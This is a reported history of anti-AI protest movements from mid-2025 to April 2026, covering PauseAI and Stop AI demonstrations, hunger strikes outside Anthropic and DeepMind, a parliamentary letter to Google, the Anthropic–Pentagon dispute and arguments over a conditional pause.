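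The protesters met at about 5.30pm near King's Cross, as they had in 2023. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* describes the mock trial outside DeepMind's offices in Handyside Street. Louis Bergman, who lobbies the US Congress about AI and had flown in from Philadelphia, wanted AI companies to face the same regulation as a meat packer or a hairdresser. One slogan at the protest was that AI companies were less regulated than sandwich shops.

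The protesters asked Google to accept that a model is "deployed" once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its future safety reports, and say for each model which governments and outside groups had tested it and when. Google could have agreed to all three demands quickly and without slowing its research. PauseAI's ultimate goal was still a moratorium on frontier AI, and the speakers also raised broader concerns. Tom Bibby, who ran PauseAI's communications, told Loubser that if anyone built an AI nobody could control, everyone would very probably die. Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, talked about law graduates in Germany who could not find entry-level jobs.

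A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was "committed to developing AI safely and securely to benefit society" and would keep adapting its testing and reporting. The statement did not address any of the three requests. Google had given it, word for word, to Foot for *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* three days before the protest.

PauseAI had told Foot to expect more than 100 people, and 100 had signed up. A roundup of AI protests published in July put the turnout at about 60, higher than any earlier count for a PauseAI protest, including the 30 to 40 people in San Francisco in October 2023. But PauseAI UK later estimated that around 60 volunteers had attended the conference, so much of the crowd may already have been in London for it. The turnout is better evidence that PauseAI could bring its most active members together than that Londoners joined them in large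 numbers.

### The politicians' letter, 29 August

Over the summer, PauseAI volunteers emailed their representatives and asked them to sign PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to DeepMind's chief executive. The letter repeated the three requests from the June protest and called Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

Sixty-three politicians from more than ten parties signed the letter, including the former defence secretary Lord Browne, the internet safety campaigner Baroness Kidron and the Bishop of Oxford. Fourteen sat in the 650-seat House of Commons, and the rest in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories asked Google to do what it had already promised, which a politician of any party could support with little risk. The letter didn't include a call for a pause, so the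 signatories had not endorsed one.

In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), Google DeepMind said that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK institute and other outside testers had checked its models, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google named three of the outside groups to TIME, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and admitted that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing the model on 25 March.

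With that admission, Google had given most of the explanation called for in paragraph VIII, five months late, but it had also confirmed the campaigners' underlying worry. The institute exists to find dangerous abilities in new models, and it could not have warned anyone about this one before the public had it. PauseAI UK has since pointed out that when Google released Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter, it had already given the model to the institute. The campaign may have contributed to that, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

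One critic thought the letter missed the point because most of the risk comes from what companies do with their models internally before release, so a report on release day would come too late. Someone who disagreed replied that the delay mattered because Google would have had a report ready if it had tested the model thoroughly beforehand.

TIME noted lapses at other companies too. xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July, and OpenAI had taken 22 days, exactly as long as Google, to publish one for its Deep Research tool. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group had picked Google because DeepMind was nearby. He concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that Britain needed regulation. The government had postponed its planned AI law, reportedly to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.

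The letter helped PauseAI UK gain access to Parliament. In December, several of the signatories spoke in a debate on AI safety that the group had proposed and helped to organise. But interest was still limited. When PauseAI UK showed a documentary about a Californian AI bill in Parliament in October, two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff came.

### Stop AI's monthly protests at OpenAI

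Stop AI began holding monthly protests outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in July, while three of its members awaited trial for the blockades. The first was on Friday 25 July, from 4.30pm to 6.30pm, under the slogans "Close OpenAI!" and "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" The group said beforehand that the protest would be peaceful. No headcount has been found for it. Stop AI also held weekly recruitment meetings in a San Francisco bar and a Berkeley pub.

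Stop AI had softened its central claim since 2024, when it put the chance of extinction above 99 per cent. In its July press release, Stop AI (2025) cited a figure of 19 per cent from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, and argued that the companies had to prove AGI absolutely safe before building it. This position is easier to defend, because a reader who thinks the risk is one in five, or one in fifty, can still agree that OpenAI should carry the burden of proof. The group was less careful when it suggested, based on one test, that OpenAI's o3 model might already be AGI, and when it declared that members would protest "until our death".

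On 7 July the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, protested outside the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mainly over his support for President Trump's budget bill. Data centres' electricity use and job losses to AI were minor themes.

### Hunger strikes in San Francisco and London

On 1 September Reichstadter, who was no longer in Stop AI, began a hunger strike by himself outside Anthropic. Two more men started one outside DeepMind within the week.

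| Striker | Place | Dates | Demand | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guido Reichstadter | Anthropic, San Francisco | from 1 September, for 30 days | Anthropic should stop endangering lives and work for an international halt, and Dario Amodei should justify the risk | He stopped, with no public response from Anthropic |
| Michaël Trazzi | Google DeepMind, London | about a week, until 11 September | Demis Hassabis should say that DeepMind will halt frontier development if all other major companies agree to | He stopped on the advice of two doctors after a fainting episode |
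| Denys Sheremet | Google DeepMind, London | from about 6 September | He joined Trazzi's strike | He was still fasting on 13 September, and the end date is unclear |

Reichstadter had fasted in protest before, for 14 days in April 2022, to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. This time he ate chicken and pasta on 31 August, then took only water, vitamins and electrolytes, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end to AI* (2025). On the first day he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's building on Howard Street and gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a meeting. He said he would keep fasting until Amodei agreed. Two days later he appealed on X to Anthropic's managers and employees to stop their "reckless actions".

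One sympathiser thought it made sense to start at Anthropic because it talks more about the dangers of AI than most of its competitors do. Amodei had signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and would look inconsistent if he ignored someone who took it literally. Anthropic also employed many people who worried about safety and might press their managers to respond.

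Trazzi began protesting outside DeepMind in support of Reichstadter. Sheremet, who had flown in from Amsterdam to join Trazzi, pointed out that Hassabis had signed the extinction statement as well.

During his hunger strike, Trazzi wrote that it seemed relatively safe and that medics near King's Cross were ready to help. On Thursday 11 September he announced that he was ending it. On Friday a 71-year-old activist, Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, sat with Reichstadter in San Francisco and considered starting her own strike. On Saturday Reichstadter, on his thirteenth day, spoke with Sheremet by video and advised him on vitamins and electrolytes. Reichstadter also retold the biblical story in which God agrees to spare Sodom if Abraham can find ten righteous people there, and said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

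On day 16, an interviewer asked Reichstadter about his strategy. He compared it to the 1963 campaign against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama, where, he said, police arrested 5,000 schoolchildren and the public's reaction led directly to the Civil Rights Act. The comparison makes his own protest look weak. Birmingham had thousands of marchers, and police attacked them with dogs and fire hoses in front of cameras. Anthropic let Reichstadter stay on the pavement, so there was little to film.

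He stopped after 30 days. According to Morgan (2026), who later went hiking with him for an UnHerd article, neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had responded to the strikes.

### Arguments about the strikes

Many people who feared AI disliked the hunger strikes. Mikhail Samin thought a hunger strike worked only when the target might realistically grant the demand or would look villainous for refusing it. He did not think a few outsiders could make a company give up its main business. He called the strikers' approach "vibe-protesting" and asked them not to risk their lives. Trazzi (2026) set out to answer his criticism in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*.

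Trazzi answered that this applied more to Reichstadter's strike than to his. He had only asked Hassabis to say that DeepMind would stop if everyone else did, which he thought was consistent with what Hassabis had already said about safety. Samin replied that the other companies would never agree unless the US government made them, so the promise would have no practical effect. He would have preferred DeepMind to ask governments to stop everybody.

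Another participant in the discussion, who was also sceptical of hunger strikes, thought this made the demand clever, because DeepMind could accept it while giving up almost nothing, and acceptance would be a publicity victory for the movement. Both were right that the promise has almost no direct effect while only one company has made it. It could become more useful as others make it too, because each company's usual excuse is that its competitors would carry on. The marches Trazzi organised in 2026 for a conditional pause were based on this reasoning.

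In January 2026 Trazzi released a 22-minute film about the strike in answer to Samin. He pointed to coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News and said that DeepMind employees had supported the strike internally. The coverage is easy to confirm, but the internal support is harder to judge from outside, since no DeepMind policy is known to have changed because of it.

In the invitation to its February 2026 march, PauseAI wrote that Hassabis had come out in support of a pause in principle, adding "So one down, two to go!" in reference to Amodei and Altman. If PauseAI was right, Hassabis had moved towards Trazzi's demand within about five months. But supporting a pause in principle is weaker than promising that DeepMind will halt, and the strike was only one of many occasions on which people had asked him about a pause.

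### November: a subpoena and a disappearance

In early November an investigator from the public defender's office climbed onto the stage of the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco, where Altman was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and served Altman with a subpoena. The office was defending members of Stop AI and was calling Altman as a witness at their trial. Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena, and on 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to whichever judge presided over the trial, KQED reported.

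The defendants were Reichstadter, Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn. All three admitted that they had obstructed OpenAI's business, and wanted a trial mainly to put the danger of AI in front of a jury. Stop AI said the trial would be the first time "a jury of normal people" had been asked about the threat of extinction from AI. The subpoena made national news, which the blockades had rarely done.

Stop AI was changing direction at the same time. In the autumn, its members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who thought people shut down when a message frightened them too much. The group began to talk about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs as well as extinction. Kirchner seems to have seen this as a retreat.

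Morgan's article has the fullest account of what followed, though much of it relies on Hall's word. Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting in November. He later returned and asked for access to the group's money. When he was refused, he hit Hall several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but Stop AI expelled him. He then disappeared, and his bicycle and camping gear were missing too.

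A member of Stop AI called the police to warn that Kirchner might be a danger to people at AI companies. On 21 November OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. The next day Stop AI announced that Kirchner had assaulted a member, and that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of companies pursuing superintelligence. It added that its members still cared about him.

It is unclear whether there was an actual threat. KQED reported that the authorities believed Kirchner had made threats against OpenAI. Members of Stop AI told Morgan that they knew of no specific threat and that the call had been a precaution. A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest on 21 November, but only because he had missed a court hearing about the blockades. Nobody attacked OpenAI's offices. Kirchner, who was 27, was still missing in July 2026.

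PauseAI condemned Kirchner's conduct and said it had no connection with him. People in Stop AI also worried about the effects of their own message. Kirchner's friends said he had been under great strain and was consumed by the thought that AI might hurt his sister. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, wrote on X that an early activist had suffered a mental health crisis, and told people to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. Nobody can know how much the message contributed to Kirchner's state, but it had obvious dangers for a small group whose members had lived together and told one another that everyone they loved might be dead within a few years.

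### December: an arrest in San Francisco and a protest about ASML

On Wednesday 3 December Reichstadter announced on X that he would keep protesting at OpenAI. A judge had barred him from the company's premises after an earlier arrest. The police arrested him outside its headquarters on Thursday for allegedly violating that order, and he was still being held without bond in the county jail on Friday. His trial with Kaufmyn and Kirchner had been due to begin that day, but the court had moved it to 29 January.

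Reichstadter was following the plan for the 2024 blockades by returning after an arrest, but there is no sign that anyone took his place outside OpenAI.

In December, protesters in Amsterdam targeted ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. It is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. Chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan use these machines to produce the processors on which companies like OpenAI and Google train their models.

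A supplier makes sense as a target for protesters who want a treaty. New AI companies can appear anywhere, and each can say that its rivals would carry on without it, but they all need many advanced chips to train a frontier model, and nearly all of those chips depend on ASML's machines. PauseAI UK cites this concentration as its reason for thinking governments could enforce a pause. The Dutch government already decides which of ASML's machines may be exported, so protesters in the Netherlands could appeal to a government with power over the chip supply.

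The same machines also make chips for phones and ordinary computers, so ending their sale would do enormous damage outside AI. It also would not affect the chips already in data centres. Tracking where the chips go, as PauseAI proposed in 2024, would be more precise, although ASML is not the company best placed to do it. No turnout figure is known for the Amsterdam protest.

### How far the protests had escalated

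The risks that individual protesters took rose sharply in 2025. Nobody is known to have gone on hunger strike for this cause before September, and the blockaders of 2024 and February 2025 faced charges for minor offences. By December one man had fasted for 30 days and another had collapsed or come close to it. Reichstadter could now go to jail for returning to OpenAI's door, even if he did not chain it shut.

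The crowds did not grow to match. The largest counted crowd in these seven months was the 60 people outside DeepMind, and three people took part in the hunger strikes. A hunger strike, like a blockade, can show commitment without a crowd, but it cannot show politicians that many voters share the strikers' belief.

The organisations themselves did not become more radical either. PauseAI's demands on Google were milder than anything it had asked for in 2023, and they brought 63 politicians' signatures and a disclosure from Google without any arrests. Stop AI took advice from members of Extinction Rebellion on looking after its own people. It held its last public event of the year, which it called a Vigil for Humanity, at San Francisco City Hall instead of an AI company's office. Members stood with lanterns at dusk and prayed for the protection of every human life, including those of AI company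 employees.

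## January to April 2026: coalition marches in London and San Francisco

On 23 February 2026, about 100 people gathered outside the European Parliament in Brussels and asked the European Union to start negotiating a treaty to pause frontier AI. Five people attended PauseAI's first protest in the city, in May 2023.

The protest took place at the end of PauseCon Brussels, a long weekend of training for PauseAI's organisers. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review of the British chapter's work, a volunteer named Didier Coeurnelle initiated and funded the Brussels conference after attending the London one in 2025. Many of the protesters were probably already in Brussels for the conference.

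In its call to protest, PauseAI (2026) said the treaty should halt systems more capable than existing ones until safety research had made demonstrable progress. The group also wanted international oversight, including monitoring of computing power and compulsory safety tests, before companies trained larger systems. The organisers planned to put a large black box in the square to represent AI systems that nobody can see into or control.

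Earlier that day, PauseAI held a conference inside the Parliament. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reports that Stuart Russell told members most experts put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 50 per cent if companies build superintelligence. The survey that protesters cited in 2023 supports a slightly weaker claim.

Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, argued that Europe could act even if the United States refused. The Paris climate agreement had gone ahead despite years of American resistance, he said, and the EU's data protection law had changed how companies handle data worldwide. Neither is a close precedent. Foreign companies obey the data law because they want European customers, but a company could train a dangerous model in the United States without selling anything in Europe. Fournes made a stronger argument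 when he pointed to ASML's chipmaking machines and the German optics inside them, which American AI companies cannot easily replace.

Several members agreed that the danger was real. Saskia Bricmont, who had asked PauseAI for more public support, said political momentum was building towards a moratorium.

### No protest in New Delhi

The fourth AI summit had taken place in New Delhi the week before, from 16 to 20 February. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

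PauseAI had organised protests around each of the three earlier summits, but for the India summit it asked supporters to sign a petition and email policymakers. Its Australian chapter advertised a workshop in Canberra in *India Impact Summit* (2026), which warned that safety might disappear from the agenda. The event page shows that one person signed up.

The only known protest at the summit itself was against a trade agreement with the United States, not AI development. NDTV (2026) reported that members of the Youth Congress, part of India's main opposition party, took off their shirts and shouted slogans against the agreement.

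### The London march, 28 February

PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, the new British group that campaigns for citizens' assemblies, organised the London march together. Real Media's *Pull the Plug* names two smaller supporters: Mad Youth Organise, which wants a tax on technology companies to fund mental health programmes, and Black Sox, which works for global equity for Africa and the Global South. Another group, Assemble, ran the discussion afterwards.

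The two main groups, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, had separate sign-up pages and demands. On its page, PauseAI asked the chief executive of every AI company to support a "pause in principle", meaning they would support a pause if everyone else paused at the same time and independent auditors checked compliance with the treaty. Pull the Plug's *March Against The Machines* (2026) instead asked government ministers to fund citizens' assemblies on AI, advised by experts, and to carry out the assemblies' decisions.

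The marchers met around noon outside OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road and walked to Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, stopping for speeches at each. PauseAI had promised a legal march arranged with the police. In an unfriendly Spectator column, *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, Evans (2026) wrote that the crowd held up a number 73 bus and then blocked three lanes of traffic near Euston Road, trapping an ambulance for a few minutes. Six security guards lined up across Meta's entrance. Outside, the march's host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and they shouted "no" each time.

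Many of the speeches were not about frontier AI. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a case against Apple worth £1.5 billion to 36 million App Store customers, talked about monopoly power and health misinformation. She wanted regulators to have the money to audit algorithms. Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at the University of York, said that developers had asked for 50 gigawatts of electricity for about 140 new British data centres, while the whole country's demand had peaked at 45 gigawatts on the coldest day that February. Developers may not build all the sites for which they requested power.

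PauseAI's own speakers stayed closer to its main concern. Fournes, who had left the AI industry after twelve years, encouraged whistleblowers and wanted the public to see work on AI as antisocial. He also welcomed the mixed crowd, saying in a speech reported by Transformer that "we do not agree on everything" but that they had all concluded AI development should slow down. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, warned about autonomous weapons and compared the moment to the arrival of nuclear weapons, when countries had shown that they could choose to cooperate.

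A young marcher started the chant "If they build Big AI, every one of us will die", and others took it up. Few of the companies' employees can have heard it, because the march was on a Saturday and, as sayyesdono complained in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, the offices were closed. The march did attract passers-by. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer for the climate group describes meeting a lawyer who saw the march going past and walked alongside to ask what it was for. He used AI every day to draft documents and was worried about his job. When he asked about her biggest fears, she thought of warfare and surveillance but began with data centres because they were easier to explain to a stranger.

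The day ended in a church hall in Bloomsbury with free food and a people's assembly. Dozens of people sat at tables, discussed what worried them and what should be done, and chose someone to report to the room. One participant recalled that extinction came first in the final summary, followed by a long list of other concerns. People at another table had all agreed that users should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp.

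Estimates of the crowd run from 100 to "thousands", partly because people counted different parts of the day.

| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evans | 100 | opening rally |
| Real Media | "a couple of hundred" | march |
| Transformer | 300 | march at its peak |
| PauseAI (2026) | more than 300 | march |
| Pull the Plug, quoted by Transformer | 500 | whole day, including the assembly |
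| Extinction Rebellion UK | "thousands" | march |

The last figure is not credible, since both organising groups had reason to count generously and neither claimed more than 500. Even a crowd of 300 would have been five times the size of the one outside DeepMind eight months earlier. Five days before the march, PauseAI had predicted only "over 100".

### What the alliance gained and what it left unresolved

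PauseAI gained a much bigger crowd than it had ever gathered alone, and coverage in MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal. Pull the Plug, only a few months old, gained a partner with an established London membership and nearly three years' experience of running protests.

*One year of PauseAI UK* reports that PauseAI and Pull the Plug brought "equal numbers" to the march. One marcher guessed from the sign-up pages that Pull the Plug had brought three times as many people as PauseAI. By that estimate, about 75 of the 300 marchers came from PauseAI, not many more than had attended its protest the previous summer.

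Some people on each side thought the other had dominated the day. One marcher, who expected superintelligence to kill everyone but otherwise liked AI, thought most of the speeches were generic complaints about big technology companies. The marcher was also put off by a chant telling "techbros" to get back in the basement, and PauseAI UK's members argued about the word for days. Sayyesdono, who cared about present harms, heard far too much about AGI. Sayyesdono thought that warning that AI might become all-powerful flatters the companies by repeating their hype, and has little to do with how most people encounter AI.

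This is partly a disagreement about facts. If AI is mostly an overrated product, there is little reason to fear that companies will soon build a superintelligence, and a treaty to stop them would be a distraction. If companies are close to building one, the electricity use of data centres is a minor problem by comparison. People who hold these two views can march together as long as they don't have to agree on which law to pass first.

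Their demands might also conflict. Pull the Plug wanted the government to carry out whatever the citizens' assemblies decided, but an assembly might reject a pause. One musician at the march favoured a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses of AI, but such a scheme might still let companies train larger models. The gathering in Bloomsbury could not show what a real assembly would choose, because it was made up of people who had just been on a march, and a real assembly would draw its members from the whole population.

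Before the march, some people who worried about superintelligence had argued against any such alliance. One thought the movement's main problem was getting people to understand what the companies were trying to build. This person believed the policies that would help were so drastic that politicians would consider them only once they understood the danger, and that talk of present harms got in the way. A PauseAI volunteer replied after the march that most of the public had hardly thought about superintelligence, and that fear of losing power to AI was a coherent first step towards fear of extinction. PauseAI UK's strategy similarly presents lost jobs, autonomous weapons and extinction as stages on one scale that people move along as AI becomes more powerful. But the group also describes itself as focused on future AI, and regards its name as protection against watering down its demand.

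### The Pentagon dispute and QuitGPT

The march coincided with a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which wanted to change the terms on which it used Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the changes could permit mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request," Amodei said in a statement quoted by Local News Matters (2026).

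On Friday 27 February the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Hours later OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* notes that the US government had previously reserved the label for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic the following Thursday, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave military contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's models.

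OpenAI, which had banned military uses of its products until January 2024, had now agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified network. *‘Don’t Support Bootlickers’* (Reed, 2026) reports that Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. These sound like the limits Anthropic had just lost its contract for defending. In a leaked memo, Amodei, a competitor with a grievance, called OpenAI's safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone and called its assessment out of date. But Altman soon conceded that the agreement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 3 March that OpenAI was trying to change it.

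Anthropic did not object to military work in general. The armed forces were already using Claude in operations against Iran, and Anthropic had recently entered a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms. Amodei said he objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough to operate them.

In response, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to boycott ChatGPT. It said more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but Farrant (2026) explained in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that this included people who had shared boycott messages as well as those who had cancelled subscriptions. Snappr's *Tech backlash grows as OpenAI faces protest over military AI ties* recorded chalk messages outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, including "Show the contract".

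QuitGPT called a rally there for Tuesday 3 March, from 4pm to 6pm. Platformer put the crowd at about three dozen people, Business Insider's *I was at a QuitGPT protest* at 40 to 50, and Snappr at 50 to 75. The protesters chanted "1, 2, 3, 4, we don't want a robot war!" and told OpenAI's employees to quit. One organiser wore a cardboard robot mask and gave his name only as the Last Friendly Robot. He said he had worked in technology and that people had come to Silicon Valley to build things that made others free.

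The protesters' motives varied widely. River Bellamy, a software engineer, was angriest at the government for punishing a company that refused a contract. Rick Girling, a retired teacher, disliked billionaires and feared killer robots. He pointed to a picture of a killer robot on a sign, and Platformer's reporter told him that it was an AI-generated joke. David Krueger, a computer science professor, told the crowd that AI would kill everybody. Krueger hoped for a "broad anti-AI coalition", but the reporter was unsure whether one existed.

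Most of the people the reporter spoke to used AI regularly, and several were loyal to Claude. A boycott of one company suits them, but it does little to slow frontier AI if customers switch to a competitor. Perrin Milliken, who worked for a climate nonprofit, had felt pushed to switch from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini. QuitGPT also recommended open-source alternatives, according to Roya News' *Campaign Urges Boycott of ChatGPT After Controversial Deal*. Some of those would be models whose weights anyone can download, and Elmore had protested at Meta in 2023 against releasing weights this way.

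The dispute was still useful to the wider movement because it gave people an example of harm from AI that didn't depend on a forecast. Social Change Lab research seen by Transformer found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Yet the London marchers Transformer's reporter asked had not been following the dispute, though he had expected everyone to be talking about it. The reaction in San Francisco was quick but small, and OpenAI was already renegotiating on the day of the rally. If public pressure changed OpenAI's position, it came mostly from the boycott and the bad publicity.

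### The San Francisco march, 21 March

Anthropic had also revised its responsible scaling policy in February to remove a promise to pause development. Michaël Trazzi gave this as a reason for the march his group, Stop the AI Race, held on Saturday 21 March. The group also accused OpenAI of weakening its safety commitments as it became a for-profit corporation.

The marchers gathered outside Anthropic on Howard Street at noon. They planned to walk south to OpenAI in Mission Bay, then west to xAI in the Mission district, with speeches at each office, and finish with a celebration in Dolores Park. Trazzi announced a coalition that included people from PauseAI, QuitGPT and Humans First, and Stop AI also took part. The planned speakers included Krueger, the Berkeley professor Will Fithian and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence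 could kill everyone.

About 140 people had signed up two days beforehand, and the event page's final count was 189. exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026) reported "nearly 200" marchers, while Campbell's *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (2026) mentioned only "dozens" outside Anthropic at the start. The figure of nearly 200 is so close to the number of sign-ups that it may not be an independent count. If it is roughly right, the march was several times larger than any earlier protest against frontier AI in San Francisco with a known headcount. One placard read "Stop the race it's paws-ible", and another "Your safety plan will fail".

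The White House had just released a plan for national AI legislation. President Trump wanted Congress to protect children better while limiting AI companies' liability. Scott Wiener, a California state senator who had written AI safety legislation, said Trump was not interested in smart policy that promoted innovation while trying to get ahead of the risks. Washington was unlikely to impose a pause, so the marchers had some reason to appeal to the companies' chief executives.

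### Why a conditional pause is cheap to promise

Trazzi's group wanted each chief executive to commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world "credibly" did the same. This wording is from the July march, as quoted in Sloan's *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026). The condition is meant to address the companies' usual reason for carrying on, that anyone who stops alone will fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

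Whether the companies are in that position depends on what they want. The table ranks four possible outcomes, with 1 as the best, for a company that mainly wants to win the race and for one that mainly fears losing control of AI.

| Outcome | Wants to win | Fears losing control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone pauses | 2 | 1 |
| It continues while the others pause | 1 | 2 |
| Everyone continues | 3 | 3 |
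| It pauses while the others continue | 4 | 4 |

A company that wants to win and a company that fears losing control will both continue if they expect their rivals to continue. If the rivals actually stop, the company that wants to win will still continue because it benefits from having no competition, which is the prisoner's dilemma. The company that fears losing control will stop too, because it most wants everyone to pause, so it only needs to be confident that the others have stopped.

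A conditional promise never requires either company to pause while a major rival continues. Each company gives up only the chance to carry on alone after everyone else has stopped, which it wouldn't want to do anyway if it sincerely feared losing control. Refusing to make the promise is therefore awkward for chief executives who have warned about extinction.

Several leaders of AI companies have described themselves as unwilling participants in the race. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, to give regulation and society time to catch up. "I think so," Hassabis said. He added that he had long dreamed of the best researchers taking the final steps to AGI together, in an international laboratory like CERN. According to Stop the AI Race, Amodei said at the same meeting that he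 and Hassabis would "figure something out" if the race were only between the two of them. Musk said in an interview quoted by Real Media that he would certainly slow AI down if he could.

PauseAI treated Hassabis's answer as a victory, but he had said a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. He also called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment". Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, which otherwise preferred Hassabis to Amodei and Altman, pointed out that his answer was easy to give because nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reported that by July he had gone further and wanted companies to show new models to an American standards body 30 days before launch. He also suggested a coordinated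 slowdown if the body found major risks.

### From a promise to a pause

Even if every chief executive made the promise sincerely, each company could keep training and truthfully say that it was waiting for the others. To turn the promises into a pause, the companies would also have to agree on a date or event that would oblige them all to stop together. Trazzi told Campbell he thought "we can enforce this pausing of AI" once everyone had agreed to the conditional pause. PauseAI's version deals with part of the problem by requiring everyone to pause at the same time under a treaty.

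An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, based the decision to pause on tests for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, and other developers would pause related work once they heard. No one would resume until they had studied the capability and put safety precautions in place. This defines when companies should stop, but it depends on them to test their own models honestly and report results that will halt their own research.

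Somebody would also have to decide what counts as pausing. A company could stop large training runs but use its existing models to find better training methods, then resume training from a stronger position. It is also unclear which companies count as major labs. If the list is short, a company outside it can catch up while the others wait. A long list lets one small company release all the rest from their promise by not pausing.

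Inspectors could check large training runs more easily than research, because such runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. In their draft treaty on superintelligence, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research. They make verification a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust each other. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

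When AI company employees called for a coordinated slowdown that month, critics raised objections that apply equally to the conditional pause. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, doubted the companies' sincerity: "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web reported that others suspected the big companies of seeking rules that would keep out new competitors.

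A company need not pause until the Chinese labs do, so Catalini's objection does not defeat the promise. But it is a reason to think the condition may never be met without a treaty, and Kratsios had just rejected global governance in New Delhi. Sinofsky's complaint leaves out the disadvantage of stopping alone, though it is fair to ask for some evidence that the companies would stop if that disadvantage disappeared.

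The best reason to doubt that a promise would bind is that Anthropic had already made a public commitment to pause and then dropped it. The marchers went to Anthropic to complain about this and to ask for another public commitment, which it could drop in the same way. A new promise would embarrass a chief executive who broke it, and would give campaigners and politicians something to cite, as the Seoul commitments had with Google. Only a contract or a law could force the company to keep it. None of the three chief executives is known to have made the promise in response to the march, and Trazzi's group marched for it again in July.

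### The attack on Sam Altman's home, 10 April

On Friday 10 April someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. Goldman identified the accused as Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20. He allegedly then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down.

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member, but he had used both groups' online forums. PauseAI said that he had joined its public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which "contained explicit calls to violence". In one, from 3 December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The message seems sinister mainly in light of the later attack, since a PauseAI supporter could have written the same thing to recruit people for a lawful march.

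His question on Stop AI's forum, several months before the attack, was more worrying. According to the group, he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped using the forum.

When the attack happened, Elmore was travelling to Washington to prepare for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. When she landed, people began asking her about the suspect. She said that PauseAI US vetted its volunteers, that the Discord server belonged to the separate global organisation, and that her group was being "really smeared" by the connection. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack.

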